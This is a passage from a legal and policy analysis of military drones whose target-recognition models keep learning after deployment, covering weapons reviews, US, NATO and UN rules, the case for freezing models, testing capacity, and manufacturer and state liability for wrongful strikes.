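Wood and Hamilton (2026) warn in *Winning by the Rules* that testing for a review can take longer than a company needs to build the next version of a model. Suppose engineers finish a version every 14 days and one team needs 20 days for each review. In 140 days, the engineers will produce 10 versions and the team will review 7. Every approval will arrive after the engineers have finished a newer version. If the reviewers find a defect, the engineers may have to correct every later version built on the faulty one.

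Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. The advisers would help when a company asked, but would not supervise it. This could prevent expensive mistakes, but a careless company might not ask. An adviser who has helped to design a weapon may also be reluctant to find fault with it, so somebody else should make the final decision. Wood and Hamilton acknowledge that lengthy tests would still be necessary.

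Others want to move reviews, which senior lawyers in the Pentagon now conduct, closer to the front. In the Lieber Institute article, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe the Army's central office as a "single point of failure" that can't keep pace with wartime changes. They suggest that military lawyers in the field could write preliminary reviews, or that the central office could review a basic system once and let regional commands review later modifications. They also want the Army to define when retraining an approved weapon on new enemy tactics requires another review.

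Michael Meier makes a similar case in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025). Soldiers in Ukraine modify their drones constantly, and he considers it unrealistic to send every change to the Pentagon. He argues that lawyers near the front should conduct reviews with help from the central office, and that only a significant change should raise the question of a new review.

Buchan's main reservation is that commanders and their legal advisers may not understand a complex AI system or be able to reach the engineers who do. They may also lack the knowledge of human rights law that some reviews require. Central approval of a basic system with strict limits on its learning would reduce this problem. The lawyer in the field would then only have to decide whether an update stayed within those limits, which is much easier than deciding whether a new kind of weapon is lawful.

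### Access, experts and differing units

McFarland and Assaad recognise that reviews in the field may be impractical. Reviewers may be unable to reach a weapon during combat, and too few people may understand both its software and the law. If each weapon learns separately, each may need its own review.

For a fleet of 100 patrol drones that learn on board, a monthly review lasting two days per drone would take 200 days of work a month. That would keep about seven teams busy without a day off. Reviewing a sample wouldn't solve the problem. If 2 of the 100 drones have learned something dangerous and reviewers choose 10 at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the two is

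1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) ≈ 19%

Automated tests could help by making each drone report when its behaviour has changed enough to need a review. McFarland and Assaad mention research on this but expect it to be only part of a solution. The tests would also need to compare the drone's outputs with correct answers from another source.

*Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence*, a 2019 ICRC blog post that is not formal ICRC policy, lists 16 points for reviewers. One is whether a state can monitor the weapon continuously and set thresholds for switching it off or reviewing it again. Such a threshold could solve part of the access problem. If nobody can inspect a drone by the date its review is due, the drone could revert to the last version that lawyers approved. The army would temporarily lose what the drone had learned since then, but would not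 be using a weapon whose approval had expired.

Fleet retraining reduces all three problems. Lawyers can work away from the front, and one review covers every drone that receives the update. Lawyers still need enough time to review each update before its release, and reports from the field on what has gone wrong.

### Approving changes in advance

American medical regulators have faced a similar problem. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its original application, in what is called a predetermined change control plan. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December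 2024, described in the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), and published a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the three parts of a plan describe the permitted changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them and what results they must achieve, and assess their benefits and risks. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans for 28 of the 168 devices (16.7%) in its 2024 sample.

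Fibresolve, one of the devices with a plan, helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers updated it. They trained and tested the new version on different patients. It had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for correctly clearing patients without it. The developers also had to show that it was not inferior to the old version for particular groups of patients. Fibresolve's model stays fixed between updates, so it corresponds to fleet retraining rather than on-board learning.

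A plan for the vehicle-recognising drone could allow engineers to update it to recognise new disguises on tanks it may already attack. The plan could require every update to pass a regression test, with a separate limit on mistakes about each kind of civilian vehicle. New classes of target and lower attack thresholds would need a full review. This would meet McFarland and Assaad's condition, because reviewers would decide in advance what could change. Article 36 does not prescribe a method of review, so a state could adopt such a plan without amending the treaty.

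The comparison with medicine has limits. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, but a strike may destroy the evidence of what its target was. Unlike lung disease, an enemy will look for weaknesses in every new version. A test set that represented the battlefield when reviewers approved the plan may therefore be out of date by the time engineers use it. Proportionality also depends on the circumstances of each attack, so no fixed pass mark can settle it in advance.

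Oversight of weapons is also weaker. The FDA is separate from the companies that want to sell devices, and it can refuse permission. Under Article 36, the state that wants a weapon also reviews it, usually in secret. A state could approve a plan so vague that it allows nearly any update, and outsiders might never find out.

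## What do states require, and should learning be switched off?

Several governments and alliances have published rules on military systems that change after they are deployed. None bans on-board learning outright, and few bind anyone outside the issuing government's armed forces.

### The American directive

The most detailed public rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. Once an autonomous weapon has passed its first operational tests, the armed forces must verify and test any further change to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. This includes regression testing, automated where feasible. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains that the duty to retest covers changes to a system's "operating state", including those caused by machine learning.

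"Operating state" is a term from conventional software. A drone's operating states might be searching, tracking and attacking. If an update makes the drone mistake tractors for military vehicles, it still has the same states, but a tractor can now trigger the switch from tracking to attacking. A tester who looked only for new states would miss this. The broader duty to test any change covers such an update, as long as testers count new parameters as a change.

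An army that retrains its fleet can comply by testing each version before release. On a strict reading, a weapon that learns on board would need new tests after every update and before its next attack. This would rule out almost any recogniser that adapts during a mission.

The directive binds the department's own personnel. It is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress, and neither a foreign state nor an injured civilian can enforce it. The deputy secretary can waive the review by senior officials, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

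The directive is being revised. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua article relaying Washington Post reporting. That deadline passed in early September, and by late that month the government had not published a new version. Tan adds that several provisions of the current directive resemble safeguards that American diplomats had just helped remove from a United Nations text. This suggests that the revision may weaken these provisions, but it doesn't show that the duty to retest will disappear.

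### Promises among allies

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Under the declaration, states should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that the critical safety features of "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI have not been degraded. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It is not legally binding, and no body checks whether states follow it.

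The sentence is weaker than the American directive because a state could satisfy it by letting its drones learn on board and monitoring them for trouble. In the earlier example, a fleet carried out 50 engagements a day, investigators established the facts for 10 of them, and the army needed 80 days to notice that a 1% rate of wrongful attacks had doubled. A state could therefore keep the promise and still discover the loss of a safety feature only after about 40 additional wrongful attacks.

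Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted principles for AI in 2022. One requires systems to be reliable and perform within acceptable limits, and calls for regular review and testing of those limits, particularly as systems "learn and evolve over time" or enter new surroundings. A November 2024 ministry directive, JSP 936, turned the principles into instructions for project teams. These rules are binding ministry policy. They allow a system to learn in service but require the ministry to keep producing evidence that it still works. The reliability principle sets no interval between tests and no error rate, so its effect depends mostly on the officials who apply it.

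NATO's members agreed on six principles for AI in 2021, including reliability and governability. For reliability, members should test a system within a well-defined use throughout its life. For governability, people must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles are political commitments, and each member tests its own weapons. NATO's revised 2024 strategy calls for a shared network of testing facilities, which could help smaller members that can't afford to test every update themselves.

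### The draft United Nations text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement.

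The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It also asks states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and calls for tests that include realistic simulations. The draft would prohibit using a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires.

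The draft doesn't define "mission parameters", but elsewhere it mentions limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. If the term covers only these settings, the clause would prohibit a drone from extending its own patrol area. It would still allow the drone to change its recogniser until it classified tractors as military vehicles, because the target type would still be set to "military vehicles". If the term also covers what the drone classifies as a military vehicle, the clause would rule out most on-board learning in target recognition. Both readings allow fleet retraining, because people decide on each release.

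The clause was probably still in the draft on 3 September 2026, the day before the group finished. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's session, records the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, going through the latest changes. He preferred "material" to terms such as "substantially", which he considered ambiguous. One of the clauses he reworded this way seems, from its position in the draft, to be the one on learning.

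Yu (2026) writes in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that American and Russian diplomats then revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours and deleted a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. According to Tan, they also removed references to ethical considerations and to human review of targets that AI had identified. Both articles rely on the Washington Post, which cited anonymous sources and documents. Austria publicly confirmed part of this account. Its delegate regrets, in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute.

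None of these accounts lists the clause on learning among the deletions, so it may have survived. Even if it did, losing "predictable and reliable" would matter, because those words would have put the burden on an army to show that a changed weapon still behaved as expected. On-board learning makes that especially hard.

The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the meeting. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that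 would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three the conference had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions.

The text currently creates no obligation for any state. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide only then whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward.

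The table applies these rules to the vehicle-recognising drone.

| Text | Whom does it bind? | Monthly fleet update, tested before release | Recogniser that learns during a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | American forces, until the Pentagon changes it | Complies if tests find no loss of safety | Hard to reconcile with the duty to test every change |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Nobody in law | Complies | Could comply if monitoring is good enough |
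| British principles (2022) | The Ministry of Defence, as policy | Complies if the ministry checks the performance limits again | Could comply only with frequent tests in service |
| NATO principles (2021) | Members, politically | Complies if the tests cover the new version | Could comply only with continued testing and a way to switch the drone off |
| CCW draft (December 2025) | Nobody | Complies after a review of any significant change to targeting | Depends on the meaning of "mission parameters" |

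### The case for freezing the model

The simplest rule would forbid a weapon from changing its own model after it leaves its testers. The best argument for this rule is that commanders must judge in advance what an attack will do, and they can rely on test results only if the model hasn't changed since it was tested.

An army can also easily check a freeze on its own weapons. A short program can turn a model's parameters into a digital fingerprint that changes if even one parameter does. A soldier could compare a drone's fingerprint with that of the approved version in seconds. The check would also have to cover any memory or adjustable threshold. It would not help foreign inspectors much, since no army is likely to open its weapons to them, and they can't tell from the outside whether a weapon learns.

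The ICRC comes close to this position without stating it. In 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A recogniser that changes itself between attacks would have difficulty passing that test. In its summary of a working paper from August 2026, the ICRC (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. The summary does not mention learning, but the restriction on targets would limit the damage learning could do. A tank is military by nature, while a baker's truck becomes a military objective only through its use. The drone would therefore not be allowed to attack trucks that look civilian, though it could still learn to mistake a tractor for a tank.

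China's position is less strict than it appears. In a 2018 paper for the CCW group, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it wanted to discuss: lethality, the absence of human control throughout a task, the impossibility of stopping the device, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution", meaning that the device learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations. In 2022 China used a similar list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify, so a drone that learned to attack tractors would fall outside the definition if its operators could switch it off.

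The main objection to freezing is that the enemy doesn't freeze. A frozen model gets worse as the enemy changes its disguises, and it may endanger civilians too, because it repeats any mistake it already makes. Supporters of freezing can reply that frequent tested releases recover much of the benefit of learning. A simple model shows how much. If a recogniser's detection rate falls by s percentage points for each day its training data age, the average loss is

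average loss = s × (L + R/2)

Here L is the age of the data in days when a new version reaches the drones, and R is the number of days between releases. Suppose s is 1 and L is 5. Over an eight-week campaign, a drone that never gets an update loses 33 points on average. Releases every two weeks cut the average loss to 12 points, and weekly releases to 8.5. Fortnightly releases therefore recover 64% of the performance that an ideal weapon would recover by adapting instantly and perfectly, and weekly releases recover 74%.

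In this calculation, three more days of tests before each fortnightly release raise the average loss only from 12 to 15 points. The comparison with an ideal learner also favours on-board learning, since a drone that labels its own images may get worse instead of better. But the formula assumes a steady decline. If the enemy introduces a disguise overnight that defeats the recogniser completely, the drones will miss the disguised vehicles until the next release, and on-board learning could in principle respond sooner.

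Jamming can cut the link to a drone in flight, but soldiers can still install an update by cable before take-off. On-board learning has its clearest advantage in machines that stay away for weeks, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol.

### The case for learning within limits

Most of the official texts allow a system to change as long as somebody keeps checking it. The argument for allowing change is strongest where learning protects civilians. In the Drone case, a frozen model would keep mistaking traditional clothing for a target until engineers sent out a correction. Boothby distinguishes learning to recognise civilians from learning to loosen legal constraints, and this distinction supports letting a weapon correct such a mistake sooner.

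Much of what a weapon could usefully learn has little to do with choosing targets. A drone might learn how its motors respond in cold air, or which radio channels the enemy is jamming. Designers can measure the results and limit them with fixed rules. An absolute freeze on learning would forbid this too, with little gain in safety. But designers can't yet reliably limit learning in the software that recognises targets.

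One possible compromise is to let a weapon learn only to be more cautious. Suppose engineers freeze the recogniser but allow the drone to raise its attack threshold, which starts at 0.90. If 9 of 900 civilian objects score at least 0.90, then at most 9 can score at least 0.95. For any given set of objects, raising the threshold can prevent wrongful attacks but cannot add any. The army could therefore test the worst case for mistaken targets by retesting the drone at the original threshold.

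This guarantee no longer holds if the recogniser also changes, because the scores then change. The drone may also become less useful. An enemy could put out decoys until the drones learned to hold fire on real tanks, which might then get through to attack a town. Commanders would need a way to restore the original threshold, and should be able to do so without approving anything new.

The middle position, allowing learning within limits, also depends on armies actually checking those limits. A policy can easily require testing throughout the life cycle, but a fleet of 100 drones that each learn separately would need millions of trials a year to show even a modest error rate. An army that can't run those trials is in effect allowing the drones to learn without limits.

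### The case for leaving it to commanders

Some states want no special rule for learning. Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye states that the text's references to control and human judgment neither create standards beyond existing law nor require constant direct control.

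The best argument for this view is that the danger depends on where and how a commander uses a weapon. A drone that has learned unpredictably may threaten nobody over empty sea but be far too dangerous over a market. The law already forbids the attack on the market, whatever the technology. But a rule about model updates could soon be out of date, and could forbid a new kind of learning that proved safer than a frozen model. Russia adds that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians, in which case restricting them would lead to more deaths.

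However, commanders can apply the general law only if they know what their weapon will do. A lieutenant in the field cannot know, for example, that last week's update tripled the errors on farm vehicles unless someone has tested the update and passed on the result. A rule that leaves everything to the commander does not require anyone to do this. Other states also cannot tell whether an army complies with such a rule, because an army that never tests its updates can claim to exercise control in its own way.

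For target recognition, frozen models updated through frequent, tested releases look like the best of these options today. They adapt somewhat more slowly to an enemy that changes its tactics, but people can find a fault before it spreads. Learning on board is easier to defend for functions that engineers can measure, or if it can only make the weapon more cautious. This judgement would change if researchers found a dependable way to limit what a recogniser learns.

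### Can the testers keep up?

Testing frequent releases takes people and equipment. The United States has cut independent testing while planning to speed up military AI. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons, to shrink from 94 people to about 45. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. His January 2026 AI strategy listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding.

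Suppose the armed forces have 20 types of learning weapon and update each every two weeks. That makes 520 updates a year, or two every working day. If the office looked at all of them, each person would have to cover about 12 a year, up from 6 before the cut, on top of ships, aircraft and missiles. The cut reduces the number of people who can challenge a service that wants its weapon approved, but it doesn't halve the number of testers, because the services' own test agencies run most of the tests.

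By contrast, a new software instruction requires Pentagon organisations to verify an AI system's performance before deployment and monitor it continuously in operation, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, also requires them to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to create or test software. These records would let investigators trace a wrongful attack to a particular update.

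The instruction also requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. If this applied to a weapon's parameters, it would rule out on-board learning in target recognition without human approval. But the requirement appears among rules for code written by AI tools, and it is unclear whether a parameter changed by training counts as such code. The instruction covers software in general, so it doesn't specify how often testers should check a drone's decisions against ground truth.

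The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command has a tight schedule. The deadlines Vincent lists from the memo of 30 November 2026 include guidance on careers in robotics by 4 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year, and a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. None of the published milestones concerns testing. The memo is one page long, so a testing plan may exist elsewhere. But the command is due to start work in October 2027 and would need test ranges, protected image sets and trained staff by then.

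The June memorandum could also affect what happens when an update goes wrong. It bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. This prevents a supplier from switching off a weapon during a war because of a contract dispute, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault would probably have to persuade the armed forces to withdraw the model.

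Automation can make up for some of the lost staff, since software can run thousands of regression tests overnight and AI can write many of them. But people are still needed to investigate strike sites and to organise field trials in which soldiers try to deceive the drone. These are the slowest parts of the work, and none of the American plans made public in 2026 adds people to do them.

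## What must manufacturers do, and when are they liable?

A legal review can determine whether a state may use a weapon, but it provides no compensation to the family of someone the weapon kills by mistake. The family may seek it from the manufacturer, which often knows more than the army about how the weapon learns.

Suppose that in 2027 a company in an EU country sells that country's army 1,000 drones that recognise vehicles, and retrains their model every month. To meet a deadline, it releases version 8 without repeating the tests on farm vehicles. Version 8 finds more military trucks than version 7, but is three times as likely to mistake a tractor for one. While the army is helping to defend a neighbouring EU country, one of the drones kills a farmer on a tractor there.

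### What a careful manufacturer could do

Before selling the drone, the company could list the ways its learning might fail, such as forgetting, wrong labels and corrupted data, and choose a test for each. It could also state limits on the drone's learning, and build in logs and an alarm for unfamiliar surroundings.

The company could also tell the army exactly what it has not tested, such as the recognition of farm vehicles since version 7. After the sale, it could collect field reports and correct or withdraw a faulty version.

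Much of this is compulsory for some civilian products. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously, log events and allow for human oversight. According to *Navigating product liability in high-security sectors*, by the law firm White & Case, the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Products with both civilian and military uses are not exempt. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exclusion, but according to Lutz Abel's *IT-related legal challenges for defense companies with dual-use products*, it still covers a network-monitoring tool built for the civilian market if the German armed forces buy it. Some parts of a drone may therefore have to meet civilian rules that do not apply to the drone itself.

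| Precaution | Current status |
|---|---|
| Analyse how learning might fail | The AI Act requires risk management for high-risk civilian systems; White & Case advises defence companies to assess their risks too |
| Declare learning limits | Legal scholars propose it for weapons |
| Supply logs and alarms | The AI Act requires logs for high-risk civilian systems; lawyers advise weapons makers to log the changes in each version |
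| Warn of untested conditions | A missing warning can make a company liable |
| Watch performance after sale | The Pentagon's own organisations must monitor AI in operation, but that duty does not fall directly on manufacturers |
| Correct or withdraw a faulty version | EU product liability law imposes no duty to update, but a missing safety update can make a company liable |

Contracts can add to these duties. White & Case says contracts for high-security projects set out detailed performance and disclosure requirements. Since few defence contracts are public, outsiders can't tell how many cover retraining.

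### Negligence

To win a negligence case, the farmer's family must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the reduction in the probability of harm, and L the loss. Suppose that testing farm vehicles costs €20,000 per update and lowers the chance of a fatal mistake by 2 percentage points, and that the loss from a death is €3 million. The expected benefit is 0.02 × €3 million = €60,000, three times the cost, so the company was careless to skip the test. Courts rarely have exact figures, but a company will struggle to justify skipping a cheap test for a known danger.

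The company makes a new decision with every release, so it can be negligent long after the sale. German courts also expect manufacturers to watch for dangers in products they have already sold. If the drone learns on board, there may be no release to examine. The family would then have to show that the company was careless in letting the drone learn without adequate limits, or that it ignored later reports.

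The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI, but later withdrew it, according to Chambers and Partners' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*. Negligence claims in Europe therefore still depend mainly on national law.

### Product liability for a product that keeps changing

Under product liability law, the family would have to prove that the drone was defective and that the defect caused the death, but would not have to prove carelessness. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that American courts may ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. For a drone that learns on board, one alternative is the same drone with a frozen recogniser and tested updates.

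Traditional product liability law judges a product as it was when the company sold it. This suits products that stay the same, such as ladders, better than a drone that was safe in version 1 but is dangerous by version 8. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive covers products placed on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 brought forward by a day.

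The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which helps courts interpret the articles, says more directly that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. It adds that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice about untested farm vehicles might therefore help the company in a negligence case without defeating a claim under the directive.

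A company can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps this control. *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) describes this rule as a softening of the old focus on the moment of sale. The company in the example released version 8 itself, so it can't escape liability by showing that version 1 was sound.

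The company would have a better argument if the army had taken over retraining and shut the company out. It could then say that the fault arose after it had lost control. The army would probably not become liable as a manufacturer instead, because the directive applies only to products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity. The family might then have no claim under the directive against anyone, unless it could show that the original design was defective.

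Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, the law also treats a drone as a new product if learning both makes it more dangerous and changes its performance in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee. The usual ten-year limit on claims then starts again. A substantial update in 2027 might bring a drone sold before December 2026 under the new rules, though no court has yet had the chance to decide this.

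### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

The company may have another defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law. Whether anyone could have discovered the defect is a narrower question than whether the company could have foreseen the general kind of harm.

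The defence depends on what the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed, not on what the company knew. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the relevant period lasts until that control ends. The defence should fail for version 8, because an ordinary regression test would have revealed the problem with tractors.

On-board learning makes the question harder because the company could argue that nobody could have discovered a fault the drone had not yet learned. The family could reply that the defect was the drone's ability to learn faults unchecked, which engineers already knew to be dangerous. The preamble's sentence about unexpected behaviour supports the family's argument. EU countries may also remove the defence, but new exceptions must be limited to specific product categories and serve the public interest.

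The directive gives companies less protection when an enemy contributes to the harm. A third party's role in causing the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. By the same reasoning, a company whose drone was too easy to corrupt could not reduce its liability by blaming the soldiers who corrupted its data.

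### Does the directive reach weapons?

The directive covers all movable goods, with no exclusion for military products, and selling drones to a defence ministry is a commercial activity. The law firm White & Case also treats defence systems as exposed to claims under the directive. The farmer's family can therefore probably bring a claim, though no court has tested this. The directive probably does not cover a drone that soldiers build in their own workshop, or one that a company exports directly to Ukraine, because the exported drone never enters the EU market.

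Courts would also have to decide what safety people can expect from a product designed to kill. A drone is not defective merely because it destroys a tank. People can reasonably expect it not to attack tractors, but they can't expect it to be free of mistakes, and the directive sets no acceptable error rate. Releasing a safer version 9 would not by itself prove that version 8 was defective.

If the claim succeeded, the family could recover losses from the death, but not the value of the tractor if the farmer used it only for work. The army could not claim under the directive, which protects only individuals, but it could sue the company for breach of contract. The contract may cap what the company owes the army, but it can't limit what the company owes the family under the directive.

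### Proving what the drone had learned

The family would have to explain why the drone failed, even though it destroyed itself in the attack. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that even an expert with full access to a system's documentation, training data and logs may struggle to prove what caused a failure. Several companies may also have supplied the data, labels, software and hardware.

The directive makes the family's case easier to prove. If the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the drone was defective. If the case remains excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the family need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the death. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

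These rules help less if the army holds the evidence. The company only has to disclose evidence it has, and the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties such as the army. The company could hand over the training records for version 8 while the army kept the strike video secret. If the drone learned on board, the only copy of its final parameters might have burned with it.

A missing log can create a presumption that a product is defective, but only if the law required the log. Since the AI Act excludes purely military systems, its logging rules would not help the family. Another law or the army's contract might require a log, but breaking the contract would not create the same presumption.

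### American contractors after April 2026

An American manufacturer would have additional defences. One is the government contractor defence, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) and restated in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In *Boyle*, a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and the pilot's father sued because the escape hatch opened outwards, a design the government's contract had required.

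A contractor has this defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of the dangers they involved. The Court contrasts such specifications with a contract for an air conditioner that specifies only its cooling capacity. If the contractor could have added a safety feature without breaking the contract, the defence would generally fail.

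If the Pentagon had specified only how many trucks the vehicle-recognising drone should detect, the company could have tested version 8 on tractors without breaking the contract. Its position would then resemble that of the air-conditioner supplier. The defence would be much stronger if officials had approved version 8 after seeing that it mistook more tractors for trucks. The defence would be hard to apply to a drone that learned on board, because the Pentagon could have approved the learning method but not precise specifications for behaviour that did not yet exist.

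The other defence comes from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some lawsuits against the US government but excludes those arising from combatant activities in wartime. Some lower courts had extended this protection to contractors, even those that had broken the military's instructions. In April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that extension by six votes to three.

Winston Hencely, an American soldier, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor set off a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man. The Court allowed Hencely's claim to continue because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he was suing over. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to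 reconsider their risks and prices.

The decision helps victims of weapons only in some cases. If a contractor secretly skipped a required test, the military did not authorise that choice, and the family could rely on *Hencely*. But an attack by a drone on an army's mission looks much more like "the military's own conduct or decision", and the Court left room to protect contractors in such cases. The three dissenting judges feared that trials would lead to demands for sensitive documents and the questioning of commanders. A lawsuit over a drone's targeting would raise the same concerns more strongly.

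### Should the state pay regardless of fault?

The family could also try to sue the state that used the drone. If it sued in its own country, state immunity would normally prevent the court from judging another state's military operations. It could instead sue in the courts of the state that used the drone, but the law there might protect combat decisions from lawsuits.

International law may not require any payment either. The legal scholar Diego Mauri (2024) writes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that a state is responsible if it deliberately uses an autonomous weapon against a forbidden target, or if inadequate testing or planning leads to the wrong attack. But if the state took every reasonable precaution and the weapon still chose the wrong target, which Mauri calls a "false positive", the state may have broken no rule. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians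 in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon described it as an "honest mistake". States sometimes pay victims' families in such cases without accepting that they have to.

Mauri proposes a treaty under which states would compensate people harmed by false positives, regardless of fault. Careless states would still be responsible under the ordinary rules, so they could not simply pay instead of testing. The proposal is modeled on a 1972 convention that makes a state liable, without proof of fault, for damage its space objects cause on the ground. Rebecca Crootof, whom Mauri cites, also considers the lack of compensation for civilian harm a structural gap in the law of armed conflict.

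Such a scheme would greatly help the farmer's family, because they would not have to prove what the drone had learned or who should have noticed. The family would still have to show that the attack was a mistake. If the drone had correctly attacked a tank and the explosion had killed the farmer, the attack might have been lawful and the scheme might pay nothing.

The space convention also shows that a treaty achieves little if victims can't bring claims themselves. Only states can bring claims under it, and they almost never do. After a Soviet satellite came down in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid about half of what Canada had claimed, without expressly accepting liability. Mauri therefore suggests a claims commission that individuals could apply to directly, but accepts that the states likely to field autonomous weapons first may not join.

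A more practical objection is that manufacturers would take less care if the state paid for their mistakes. In the negligence example, a €20,000 test prevented €60,000 of expected harm. If the company has to pay a share s of the compensation, the test saves it money only if

s × €60,000 > €20,000

The company would therefore need to pay more than a third of the cost. If the state paid everything and recovered none of it, the company would save €20,000 by skipping the test. It might still run the test to protect its reputation and its chances of future contracts, but the army may never find out if it doesn't.

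The amount of compensation matters as much as who pays it. If families received only €5,000 for each death, the test would save an expected 0.02 × €5,000 = €100 in compensation, so neither the state nor the company would have a financial reason to spend €20,000 on it.

The state could avoid most of this problem by compensating the family first, then recovering money from the company if it had skipped an agreed precaution. The family would be paid without a long technical dispute, and any dispute would be between the state and the company, which both have access to the logs. For this to work, the contract would have to specify the tests, allow inspections and avoid a low cap on the company's liability. A state could set this up for its own forces without a treaty.

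## When is a programmer criminally responsible?

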